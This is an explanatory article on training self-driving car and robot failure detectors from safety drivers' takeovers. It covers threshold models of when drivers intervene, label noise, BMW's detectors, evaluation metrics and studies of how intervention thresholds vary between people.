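# Safety-driver takeovers as training labels for failure detectors

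## What a takeover records, and why it is used as a label

A safety driver's job is to supervise a self-driving car under test and take control of it when needed. Taking control is called a takeover. Test cars record their cameras, sensors and controls as they drive, so each takeover comes with a recording of the seconds before it. Engineers can use these recordings to train a failure detector, a model that scores how likely the automated system is to fail now or in the next few seconds. In machine learning, a label is the answer paired with a training example. The takeover labels the recording as "failure", based on one person's judgement in traffic.

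### The safety driver's job

California's testing rules, set out in the Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, require a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor both the road and the automated system, and be able to take physical control at any time. Drivers must know the technology's limitations, and companies must train them, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, divides the driver's duties in its best-practice guide, AVSC (2019), into anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. The group also warns that the job gets harder as the technology improves, because drivers must stay vigilant for longer stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

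For labels, the most important part of the safety driver's job is anticipation. In *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers who had worked for eight Chinese companies. They describe the driver's main responsibility as assessing the risk of the scene in real time, deciding whether the car can handle it alone, and taking over before the risk occurs. Such a takeover is based on a prediction. If the driver does the job well, nothing bad happens, and the recording contains no event that an outsider could identify as the failure.

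### Takeovers and disengagements

Engineers use the broader term "disengagement" for any switch from automated to manual control, whether the human or the system starts it. Kuhn's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), separates automatic disengagements from manual ones. The system starts an automatic disengagement when the car violates a safety requirement, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles or a minimum confidence in the objects it has detected. In a manual disengagement, the human takes control when the car would have kept driving itself. Zhao, Salako and colleagues make the same distinction in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), using the terms "passive" and "active".

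The mix of the two depends partly on the car. The industry grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). According to Chu and colleagues, the Level 3 cars in their study hand control to the driver when they meet a situation they cannot manage, while the Level 4 cars put themselves into a safe state, for example by pulling over, and wait.

Manual disengagements are more useful than automatic ones for training a detector because, as Kuhn argues, they mark scenes that the system itself would have missed. An automatic disengagement mostly repeats the result of a check that engineers have already built in. The two kinds of takeover also place different demands on the driver. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) studied 304 takeover attempts by 104 participants. Prior familiarity with automated vehicles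 lowered the mental workload of takeovers that drivers chose to make, but had no significant effect on the workload of takeovers that the system demanded. Most earlier research focused on takeovers that the system demanded, so its results need care when applied to safety drivers who act unprompted.

Disengagement logs also include many events unrelated to failure. AVSC avoids the word "disengagement" because the industry uses it whenever someone switches the system off, including at the end of a test or for a rest. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies testing in the state to report who started each disengagement, until the state replaced that requirement.

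In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) gathered 16,446 takeovers by 364 ordinary drivers of cars with driver assistance. Removing the cases in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, along with cases whose context was unclear, left 6,206, a little over a third. The share would differ for safety drivers, who have other reasons to switch off the system, but a takeover alone is clearly not enough to show that the system failed. A takeover and the switch to manual control can also happen at different moments. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged.

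### What a failure detector is for

The first use of a failure detector is to warn a human. In a driving-simulator study that Kuhn cites, people who had not been watching the road needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control of the car. A warning at the moment of failure comes too late for them, so a detector should predict failures some seconds ahead. A few seconds' warning is still much shorter than 40 seconds, though drivers in that study recovered faster when they expected to take over.

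If nobody is available to take over, a high score can trigger a fallback mode that minimises danger, or a countermeasure such as giving less weight to a sensor that is likely to be misleading. After the drive, engineers can also run the detector over old logs to find hard scenes for new training data, an idea that Kuhn credits to researchers working on drones. A false alarm matters much less in a log search, where it wastes a little of an engineer's time, than in a moving car, where it may cause a needless stop or teach the driver to ignore the next warning.

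### Why takeovers make attractive labels

Crashes are the obvious label for failures, and drone researchers have used them. In one study that Kuhn reviews, they flew a drone through a forest and trained a detector on both the flights that crashed and the ones that succeeded. Nobody can collect data this way with cars on public roads, and serious accidents are rare. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its safety on the road.

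Kuhn attributes the rarity of crashes in test fleets largely to safety drivers, who step in before a dangerous scene becomes a collision. The fleet's data then contains a takeover instead of a crash. Disengagements are far more frequent than serious accidents, as Zhao and colleagues note, so a fleet can collect many of them while recording very few crashes.

Safety drivers are also in the car anyway. The California DMV requires most manufacturers to complete 50,000 autonomous miles under a permit that requires a test driver before they can apply to test without one. Labelling data by hand is usually slow and expensive. The detectors built with the carmaker BMW rest on Kuhn's point that a driver who takes control labels the scene "at no additional cost". In a press release on that work, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2021) adds that central storage lets every vehicle learn from the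 whole fleet's recordings. This provides more data, but it also pools the judgements of many different drivers under a single label.

Robot researchers call the same act an intervention and value it for a related reason. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robots' decisions, points out that an intervention can both prevent a failure and supply a training example from a state where the robot needed help. The survey describes a simple detector based on interventions in HG-DAgger, in which a driver corrects a learned controller during training. HG-DAgger uses the states where the driver took over to set a threshold on the controller's uncertainty, and the controller can then flag similar states by itself.

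A developer could avoid human judgement by writing rules for when a takeover should happen. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which uses takeover data to improve a driving model, has an expert take over when any of its fixed conditions for following, collision or restarting is met. Fixed conditions apply the same standard every time, but they cannot flag dangers that their writers did not foresee, and those dangers are a large part of the reason for having a person in the car.

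### A threshold model of the takeover

Whether a takeover happens depends on the scene and on the driver, and a simple model keeps the two apart. Let R be the true risk of a scene: how likely the automated system is to fail there, and how badly, if nobody acts. The driver cannot observe R directly and perceives

perceived risk = R + ε

where ε is an error that varies from scene to scene. The driver takes over when the perceived risk exceeds θ, that person's takeover threshold. In other words, a takeover happens when ε is greater than θ − R. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

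Pr(takeover | R) = Φ((R − θ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The chance of a takeover is one half when R equals θ. It rises steeply around that point for a driver with a small σ, and gradually for a driver with a large one.

Whether the scene needed a takeover is a separate matter, and the answer must not depend on who was driving. Let r\* be the level of risk above which a scene calls for a takeover, the same level for every driver. Four outcomes follow:

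- Justified takeover: R is above r\* and the driver acts.
- Precautionary takeover: R is at or below r\*, so the system would have handled the scene safely, but the driver acts.
- Missed takeover: R is above r\* and the driver does not act.
- Correct restraint: R is at or below r\* and the driver does not act.

A car that gets through a dangerous scene by luck has not handled it "safely" in the sense used here, and a takeover was still warranted. Zhao and colleagues describe both kinds of error in disengagement data. Some drivers intervene needlessly because they doubt the car can handle a new traffic pattern, or because the ride is merely uncomfortable. Other situations are dangerous, but neither the car nor the driver recognises them and they pass without consequence.

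These errors can come from poor perception or from an unsuitable threshold. Suppose risk runs from 0 to 10 and r\* is 5. Four imaginary drivers meet a dangerous scene with R = 7 and a harmless one with R = 3. The formula gives these chances of a takeover:

| Driver | θ | σ | Dangerous scene | Harmless scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 5 | 1 | 98% | 2% |
| Cautious | 3 | 1 | over 99% | 50% |
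| Tolerant | 7 | 1 | 50% | under 1% |
| Poor perception | 5 | 4 | 69% | 31% |

The cautious and the tolerant driver see risk equally well. The cautious driver makes precautionary takeovers and the tolerant driver misses needed ones only because they act at different levels of risk. The last driver has the ideal threshold but often makes both errors because they perceive risk poorly. In signal detection theory, "sensitivity" is how well a person tells two cases apart, and "criterion" is the point at which the person responds. If engineers knew a driver's threshold, they could allow for it when they read the labels, but they cannot recover information about a scene that the driver never perceived.

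In the model, θ combines a driver's willingness to accept risk with any constant bias in how the driver perceives it, and takeovers alone cannot separate the two. A driver who overrates the risk of every scene by two points and takes over at a perceived risk of 7 behaves exactly like a driver who perceives risk accurately and takes over at 5.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) use a similar model in *MILE*, a study of people supervising robots. They give the probability of an intervention as Φ(A − c), where A is the advantage, in long-run value, of the person's own action over what the person expects the robot to do, and c is the burden of stepping in. A corresponds to R, and c to θ. In their example, a robot moves quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop, and people are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, so the severity of the outcome matters as well as its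 likelihood. They also stress that a decision not to intervene suggests the robot's actions were good enough. The same holds for miles without a safety-driver takeover, though these are weaker evidence of safety when the driver is tolerant than when the driver is cautious.

A threshold on momentary risk may still be too simple. *Q-OIL* (2026), also a robot study, models people as intervening when the robot's progress over the last several steps falls below a threshold. With people simulated this way, six learning algorithms ranked in exactly the same order as they did with real users. A model based on how poor the robot's action was matched the real ranking less well. Six algorithms are weak evidence about individual decisions to intervene, and the robots were not cars in traffic. But a safety driver could also lose patience with a car that hesitates at a junction, and the log would then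 include a takeover that involved little risk.

### The outcome that a takeover prevents

Even a perfect record of what the driver did would not show whether a takeover was needed, because the takeover prevents the outcome that would have revealed this. Kuhn accepts that not every disengagement would have led to a crash, but treats disengagements as failures because, without actual crashes, they are the closest available events to safety-critical failures.

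Justified and precautionary takeovers therefore look the same in the log. Scenes without a takeover are somewhat more informative, because the recording shows what happened when the car drove on. A collision or near miss shows that the driver should have taken over. But if the driver should have taken over and luck prevented an incident, the scene looks the same as one where the driver was right not to intervene. Banks have the same gap in their loan data, because they learn which borrowers default but never whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

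The driving after the takeover does not show what the automated system would have done, because a human is doing it. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the switch to manual control. They measured time-to-collision, the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds. In 78.5% of the cases, the lowest time-to-collision in the five seconds after the switch was below the lowest in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch. That minimum partly reflects how quickly the driver braked, so a low value does not prove that the takeover was necessary. A comfortable gap afterwards does not prove that it was unnecessary either, because a good takeover produces one.

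The missing outcome also makes thresholds hard to measure. Calculating the percentages in the table of drivers requires knowing which scenes were dangerous. A real log gives only a count of takeovers, and a driver with a high count may have a low threshold or a harder route.

### Measuring a detector

A detector produces a score, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a cut-off. Suppose engineers test one on 1,000 short stretches of driving, of which 100 carry the label "failure":

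| | Labelled failure | Labelled non-failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 86 | 135 |
| No alarm | 14 | 765 |

The true positive rate is the share of failures that set off an alarm, here 86 out of 100, or 86%. The false positive rate is the share of non-failures that set off an alarm, here 135 out of 900, or 15%. These counts are invented, but they roughly match the results Kuhn reports for a detector predicting failures seven seconds ahead, which caught over 86% of failures with a false positive rate below 15%.

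Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 86 out of 221, or 39%. It depends heavily on how common failures are. With the same two rates and 100 failures among 10,000 stretches, the detector would raise 1,485 false alarms alongside its 86 correct ones, and precision would fall to about 5%. Failures are rare in ordinary driving, so precision measured on a test set rich in failures will be higher than the detector's precision on the road.

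Lowering the cut-off catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all cut-offs. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random failure above a random non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.6, and three non-failures score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six failure/non-failure pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Unlike precision, AUROC does not change merely because failures become rarer.

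All of these measures treat the label as correct. If a cautious driver takes over in a harmless scene, a detector that raises no alarm there scores lower than one that has learned to copy the driver's caution.

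## Training a detector on takeovers: the basic procedure

A failure detector learns from recordings of driving that ended in a disengagement and driving that did not. Engineers record test drives, extract the seconds before each disengagement, and sample stretches of undisturbed driving. They then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and choose the score that triggers an alarm. Kuhn followed these steps with BMW between 2020 and 2022 and documented each one. The neural networks are now old, but the procedure shows where a safety driver's judgement influences the detector.

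### From test drives to labelled recordings

BMW's development cars drove for six months on city streets and highways near Munich, in rain, snow, fog and sun, always with a safety driver at the wheel. Kuhn extracted 2,549 disengagements from terabytes of recordings. That is few for training a neural network, and Kuhn acknowledges that a project without a fleet would struggle to collect as many.

Kuhn kept the ten seconds before each disengagement and labelled all of them "failure". The label window is the stretch of recording given this label. A longer window would give the detector earlier examples to learn from, but a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in ten seconds, so whatever caused the disengagement may still be far away when the window starts.

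For the "success" class, Kuhn randomly selected 2,549 ten-second sequences from recordings without disengagements. The two classes total just over 14 hours of driving. Half of that is failure sequences, a far higher share than in normal driving.

Each sequence records five measurements ten times a second: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and turning rate. A ten-second sequence is therefore 100 rows of five numbers. Kuhn cut each sequence into 71 three-second samples, starting a tenth of a second apart. Every sample inherits the label of its sequence, so the sample from ten to seven seconds before a disengagement is labelled "failure", like the last three seconds, even if the scene was still harmless.

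### Training the classifier

Kuhn's first detector used only these five measurements. It was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward as it goes. It gave each sample a score between 0 and 1, which Kuhn treated as the probability of failure. Kuhn tried samples of one to five seconds, and three seconds worked best, with 78.2% classified correctly. Random guessing would get 50% because the two classes are the same size.

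Kuhn concluded that this detector relied on low speed as a sign of failure and needed more information about the scene. On average, the cars began to brake about six seconds before a disengagement and slowed noticeably in the last three, whereas in undisturbed sequences they drove faster throughout. The disengagements the detector missed happened at speeds more than 50% higher than those it caught, and it tended to raise false alarms when the car was driving slowly without trouble.

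The second detector used the front camera. Kuhn took four frames, one second apart, and subtracted each from the next. The three difference images mainly show what has moved, such as a car cutting in from the right. Kuhn stored them as the three colour channels of a single picture and gave it to ResNet50, an image classifier already trained on a million everyday photographs. Only its last ten layers needed further training, which helps when failures are scarce.

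The third detector used the car's planned path. Ten times a second, the automated system planned the next three seconds of driving. Successive plans mostly overlapped in undisturbed driving but often conflicted before a disengagement, for example when the system kept planning a lane change that the car never made. Plans can conflict while the car is still driving straight. This detector did better than the first one when the disengagement was more than three seconds away. In the final three seconds, the five measurements of the car's motion were slightly more informative.

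Finally, Kuhn averaged the three scores. Some of the older recordings did not include planned paths, so Kuhn added another month of drives and compared all the detectors on a slightly larger set of 2,624 disengagements:

| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Car's motion | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three, averaged | 89.1% | 0.956 |

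The camera contributes most. Images and planned paths together reach 88.8%, so adding the car's motion helps little. Combining the detectors helps because they make different mistakes. Kuhn doubts that any detector of this kind could catch every failure, since some disengagements are caused by events such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road.

In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) combined motion and images and reported an accuracy above 85% seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate of 20%. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* added the planned paths. The thesis then combined all three and lowered the false positive rate further.

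### Setting the alarm level

A detector that produces ten scores a second will sometimes produce a stray one, so Kuhn replaced each score with the average of the last 30, which covers three seconds. This removes brief false alarms but delays real ones. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average takes about a second and a half to pass 0.5.

The last step is to choose the alarm level. Kuhn considered a missed failure more dangerous than a false alarm, so he lowered the level for the motion-based detector from 0.5 to 0.45, where it caught 80% of failures. If its overall accuracy stayed at 78.2%, about 24% of undisturbed driving would also have set off an alarm, which would be too much for warnings in a moving car.

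### What the BMW labels leave out

Kuhn labelled both manual and automatic disengagements "failure" and reported no separate results for them. The detector therefore learned partly from safety drivers' judgement and partly from the car's built-in checks, in unknown proportions. The thesis lists separating the two kinds of disengagement as future work.

Kuhn also does not say how many safety drivers there were or who drove in each sequence. In terms of the threshold model, takeovers by cautious and tolerant drivers count as identical evidence, although a tolerant driver's takeover is a stronger sign of danger.

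Kuhn used 80% of the data for training, 10% for choices such as the size of the network, and 10% for testing. The test set contained 255 disengagements and 255 undisturbed sequences. Kuhn does not mention keeping drivers, routes or days separate across these sets, so the same safety driver or difficult junction could easily appear in both the training and the test data. If so, the reported accuracy may overstate how well the detector would work with a new driver in a new city.

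The undisturbed sequences may also have made the task easier. They came from recordings without disengagements and showed faster driving on average, so the detector could do well by telling slow, complicated streets from open roads. That would still be useful, because automated cars tend to get into trouble on complicated streets. But a high score seven seconds ahead would then indicate a difficult place more than an approaching failure. Comparing each disengagement with undisturbed driving through the same place at a similar speed would show how much of the accuracy remains.

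Kuhn's recordings continue until the system disengages, but a safety driver may start to brake or steer before then, which changes the speed, acceleration and steering angle. Some of the detector's improvement in the last three seconds may therefore come from recognising a takeover that has already begun, though this cannot explain its accuracy seven seconds ahead.

### Separating the run-up from the intervention

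Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem by labeling the human's actions separately. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, they trained a monitor for a robot arm on tasks such as assembling gears and packing coffee pods. In the first round, a person watched the robot constantly and intervened when something looked wrong. They then sorted the recorded moments into three classes: the moments just before an intervention, which they treated as failures; the intervention itself; and normal operation. Failures and interventions often occur in similar situations, and they found that separating the two made the classifier more accurate.

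The monitor also uses a second model, trained to predict what will happen after each action, to generate 200 possible continuations of ten steps each. The classifier scores these continuations, and the monitor averages the scores. It requests help only if enough of the most recent moments count as failures, which suppresses stray alarms much as Kuhn's averaging does. A separate check requests help in scenes that look unlike anything in the human demonstrations.

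Liu and colleagues tested the monitor by comparing its alarms with the moments that a human supervisor had marked by intervening. They measured the overlap as intersection over union, which is the number of time steps that both the monitor and the human marked, divided by the number that either marked. If each marks ten steps and they share four, the union is 16 steps and the score is 0.25. Across four tasks, the monitor scored between 0.21 and 0.32. The three comparison methods, none of which learned from the timing of interventions, scored between 0.04 and 0.20.

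An overlap of 0.21 to 0.32 is low, and differences between people cannot explain it, because only one person took part in each task. Timing explains some of it, because an alarm that sounds well before the human acts does not count toward the overlap, even though the earlier warning may be more useful.

The monitor was still useful. After three rounds, the robot and its human helper completed between 83% and 100% of attempts, depending on the task. With ThriftyDAgger, the only earlier method whose success rate the researchers measured on all four tasks, they completed between 58% and 88%, with a similar number of interventions. A detector can therefore match a person's judgement poorly from moment to moment and still prompt interventions in roughly the right places. However, the tasks were slow and mistakes were fairly easy to correct, whereas a warning that is a few seconds off matters more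 in traffic.

### Labels that need no takeover

Engineers can also define failure without using takeovers. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a model on recordings of ordinary human driving in Switzerland to predict the driver's speed and steering angle from camera images and recent driving. They labelled a scene "hazardous" when the model's prediction differed from the driver's choice by more than a set amount. They then trained a second model to predict whether such a difference would occur within the next two seconds.

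They divided their data into three equal parts: one to train the driving model, one to train the failure predictor and one to test both. The first two parts must be separate because a driving model makes unusually few mistakes on the data it was trained on, so a failure predictor trained on the same recordings would have too few failures to learn from.

In this method the engineers set one threshold for every driver. Hecker and colleagues tried three, ranging from 5 degrees of steering or 2 km/h of speed to 10 degrees or 5 km/h. They then used the predictor to select 10% of the driving to hand to a human, and compared this with handing over control at regular intervals. With the loosest threshold, the predictor improved safety by 52.5% over regular handovers. With the strictest, the gain was only 6.9%, possibly because small, meaningless variations in human driving counted as failures.

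A label based on a fixed threshold can still be wrong. The driving model had no information about where the driver was going, so if it predicted that the car would go straight and the driver turned right, the method recorded a failure. This is partly why many of the apparent failures were at intersections. A takeover at least indicates that someone wanted the car to stop what it was doing.

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) compared Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, with a second machine instead of a human. The second machine was a neural network that they trained to steer using 420 hours of Autopilot's driving. Their system raised an alarm when the differences between the two machines' steering angles, added up over one second, passed a threshold. They did not use takeovers to train the network, but they did use them to evaluate the alarms, on 6,500 disengagements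 started by either the driver or Autopilot.

The reported accuracy was 90.4% on equal numbers of moments from disengagement periods and from other driving. A disengagement period ran from five seconds before the switch to manual control to one second after it. Some test moments therefore came after the driver had taken control, when the detector only had to recognise a disengagement, which is easier than predicting one.

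The method did much worse on BMW's data, where Kuhn's version had an AUROC of 0.578, barely better than guessing. The motion-based detector trained on disengagements reached 0.846 on the same test. Two models can disagree about steering for reasons unrelated to danger, or make the same mistake. However, the comparison was not entirely even, because Kuhn trained the steering network on a few hours of driving instead of 420, and the BMW cars drove in cities, where there are more reasonable ways to steer than on a highway.

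*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It detects inconsistent behaviour from one moment to the next and a lack of progress on the task. It avoids the variation between human supervisors, but it can miss a robot that makes steady progress towards the wrong result.

### Takeover detectors since 2022

When Kuhn did this work, no public recordings of disengagements by autonomous cars existed. Researchers have since published large collections of recordings from ordinary drivers using driver assistance. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to predict whether assistance would end within three seconds, using 1,793 switches from assisted to manual driving. Drivers started 92.5% of these switches. The recordings include the road, the driver, the car's signals and the distance to the vehicle ahead.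 The researchers trained on 104 drivers, tuned on 26 and tested on another 20, whereas Kuhn did not describe such a split.

The researchers ran the test in two ways. In the first, the detector's input included the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. In the second, they hid those signals and ended each recording at least one second before the driver began to act. They scored both with average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all cut-offs. A detector that guesses at random scores about the share of positive examples in the test set.

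| | Average precision | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's actions visible | 0.479 | 0.120 |
| Driver's actions hidden | 0.056 | 0.035 |

The detector succeeded almost entirely by detecting takeovers that were already under way. Adding features from the driver-facing camera raised the second score only to 0.070, and giving other models 30 to 60 seconds of driving instead of five did not help. The second test included only 92 takeovers, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

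This looks hard to reconcile with the BMW detectors, which caught most disengagements seven seconds ahead. The two studies use different measures, so their scores cannot be compared directly, but differences in the labels probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues counted every end of assistance, and ordinary drivers often take over to turn or change lanes, which can happen when nothing in the scene looks dangerous. Safety drivers on a test route have fewer such reasons, and BMW's automatic disengagements followed fixed rules that a detector could learn. The BMW test may also have been easier, for the reasons given above. We won't know how much warning these labels can provide until someone repeats the second test on safety drivers' takeovers, with new drivers and the driver's actions hidden.

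Detectors of this kind are already in use. The driving model in openpilot, the driver-assistance software behind most of the BATON recordings, predicts its own disengagements. On the small part of the test data where its predictions were available, it scored 0.293 with the driver's actions visible, compared with 0.122 for guessing. The BATON researchers' own detector scored 0.771 on the same moments.

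Wang and Zhou studied 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car was closing in on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in a disengagement. To reduce the influence of the driver's actions, they limited their main analysis to episodes in which the driver had not touched the controls for three seconds beforehand, though anything the driver does after the episode begins still counts as part of the takeover. In this analysis, they tested the model on drivers who were not in its training data.

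Robot researchers have trained detectors on far fewer failures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads signals from inside the robot's own neural network. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 after learning from at most 11 failed attempts at one task and 14 at another. With so few attempts, the estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. The human operator also stopped each failing attempt early, which left only about two seconds of recording after the failure had begun. The researchers identify these short recordings, rather than the small number of attempts, as the main limit on the monitor. Safety drivers also cut recordings of failures short when they take over.

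Other recent projects use takeovers to improve the driving itself. *Learning from Mistakes* trains a driving model on the moments before and during each takeover, so the model learns both to avoid the situation and to escape it. The takeovers come from fixed rules rather than a person.

*DRARL* (2025) starts from real drivers' disengagements and looks for another road user whose movements could explain each one. If it finds one, it builds a simulation around that road user and trains the driving model there. Otherwise, it classes the disengagement as "casual" and discards it. This removes many takeovers unrelated to a failure, but it would also discard one in which the driver had noticed a danger that the car's sensors missed.

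## How takeover thresholds vary between people and conditions

A fleet's takeovers come from many drivers, so a detector trained on them learns from many thresholds at once. How much this matters depends on how far apart the thresholds are and on whether each driver keeps to the same one. Suppose that thresholds across a group of drivers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. For a driver picked at random, the threshold model becomes

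Pr(takeover | R) = Φ((R − μ) / √(σ² + τ²))

Only the sum σ² + τ² affects the curve, so a group of consistent drivers with very different thresholds can produce the same curve as a group who share one threshold but perceive risk erratically. To tell the two apart, researchers need several decisions from each person, preferably about scenes that other people also judged. This is hard to arrange in traffic but easier with robots, because many people can watch the same recording.

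### Different people supervising the same robot

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot, a tracked vehicle exploring unknown tunnels. They classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate (some knowledge of robotics or AI, but new to this simulator) and five as experienced.

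Each participant watched four recordings. In three, the robot eventually got stuck in a narrow tunnel, at a dead end, or near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the other, it passed an unexplored tunnel and took a longer one it had already covered. When participants thought the robot needed help, they placed a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to, and the recording stopped. Everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with a reference point ten seconds after the robot got stuck at the planned failure.

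Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes found a way out. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot no longer making progress. Their timing also appeared to vary less, but the researchers' test for unequal variances found no significant difference.

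Jiang and colleagues then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in timing among possible causes. They report partial eta squared, the variation due to one cause as a share of that variation plus the unexplained variation. It was 0.31 for the choice of recording and 0.10 for expertise, so the recording mattered more than expertise. Part of the difference between recordings comes from the one with the unexplored tunnel, whose timings differed significantly from those of the other three. Its planned failure came close to the end, and only a few participants noticed it.

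The published sums of squares leave about 62% of the variation unexplained by either cause, which corresponds to a standard deviation of a little under two minutes if the analysis was in seconds. People of similar expertise, watching the same recording, therefore disagreed widely about when to act. Some of this disagreement must come from lasting differences between individuals (τ) and some from each individual's inconsistency (σ), but the analysis does not separate them.

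The data could have separated them, because each person made four decisions. However, the analysis has 96 residual degrees of freedom, which is the 108 decisions minus the 12 combinations of recording and expertise. It therefore appears to treat each person's four decisions as if they came from four different people. This makes the effect of expertise look more certain than it is. If one person's decisions correlated at only about 0.2, the effect would be borderline significant in a test that accounted for the correlation. The effect of the recording is more reliable, because every participant saw all four recordings.

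An early intervention may still be needed, so the researchers continued the simulation from each waypoint and measured how much ground the robot then covered. It covered significantly more than it did alone after interventions by intermediate and experienced participants, but not after interventions by novices. Novices may often have stepped in when the robot didn't need help, but they also tended to point it in a poor direction, so some of their interventions may have been well timed but badly executed. In the recording with the late failure, the robot did better alone than with human help.

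Asking people how sure they were would not have identified the weaker interventions. Among the 19 who answered, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced participants (6.8) and well above intermediate ones (4.2).

The experiment included only five experienced operators, which is too few to generalize from. The degrees of freedom also imply that every viewing ended in an intervention, so the experiment could measure when people intervened but not how often they would fail to. Finally, the operators were placing waypoints in a simulator, without the risk of injury that comes with a late takeover in a car.

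A smaller robot study also found a large difference between operators. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) had three people with different amounts of experience correct a robot arm as it learned to hang mugs on a rack. In the first round of 25 attempts, two were in control about 16% of the time and the third 34.6%. Time in control doesn't measure the threshold directly, because the third person may have stepped in sooner or may have taken longer over each correction.

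### Drivers switching off cruise control

Drivers in road studies don't face identical scenes, but researchers can record the traffic around each decision and allow for it statistically. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017) did this in *Resuming manual control or not?*, which studied adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set speed and a set gap to the vehicle ahead. Twenty-three BMW employees, none of them developers of the system, each drove 35.5 km of motorway near Munich at rush hour. They could switch the system off with the brake or a button, or override it by pressing the accelerator. Switching off is closer to a safety driver's takeover, because drivers usually press the accelerator when they want to go faster.

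The researchers divided the drives into one-second steps and kept the 23,568 steps in which the system was active behind another vehicle. They left out actions within ten seconds of a lane change. That left 55 occasions on which drivers switched the system off and 106 on which they overrode it. Their model estimates the chance of each action in each second from the traffic, the road and a term for the individual driver, which shifts that driver's chances up or down for the whole drive. The estimates imply the following changes in the chance of switching off:

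| Change | Chance of switching off multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Driver one standard deviation more inclined to act than average | 2.4 |
| Closing on the vehicle ahead 10 km/h faster | 2.9 |
| One vehicle about to cut in within three seconds | 5.8 |
| Motorway exit less than 1,600 m ahead | 6.9 |
| Near an on-ramp | 1.7 |

A driver one standard deviation above average was about five and a half times as likely to switch off in a given second as a driver one standard deviation below, and behaved like an average driver who was closing on the vehicle ahead about 8 km/h faster. As in the tunnel experiment, though, a single event on the road could matter more than differences between drivers. The high figure near exits probably has little to do with risk, because drivers about to leave the motorway have other reasons to take control.

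The estimate of 2.4 is less certain for switching off than for overriding. Drivers switched off between zero and seven times, with a mean of 2.39 and a standard deviation of 1.83. If everyone had had the same tendency, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.5. Overrides ranged from zero to 26, with a standard deviation of 5.88, where chance would have produced about 2.1. Most of the evidence that people differ therefore comes from overrides. Varotto and colleagues used one driver term for both actions because drivers who often did one also tended to do the other often, and separate terms for the two actions did not differ significantly in size. Each person drove the route only once, so the term includes anything particular to that day, such as the driver's mood.

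*Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis of the same drives, estimates thresholds more directly. It assumes that each driver accepts a range of perceived risk. The driver switches the system off or lowers the set speed when perceived risk exceeds the upper limit, which corresponds to θ, and may speed up when it falls below the lower limit. Both limits can vary between drivers and over time for the same driver. The upper limit was lower for people who described themselves as patient and careful. Age, gender and experience with driver assistance had no significant effect on the range, though a sample of 23 people is too small to rule one out.

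Drivers also act when risk is low. Varotto and colleagues cite a field test in which Xiong and Boyle grouped automatic braking events by risk. Drivers also braked in 56% of near-crashes, 42% of conflicts and 7% of low-risk cases. The chance of acting rises with risk, as the threshold model predicts, but τ can't be separated from σ because these percentages pool all the drivers. Varotto and colleagues also cite a field test by Viti and colleagues, in which only 5–10% of switch-offs involved hard braking.

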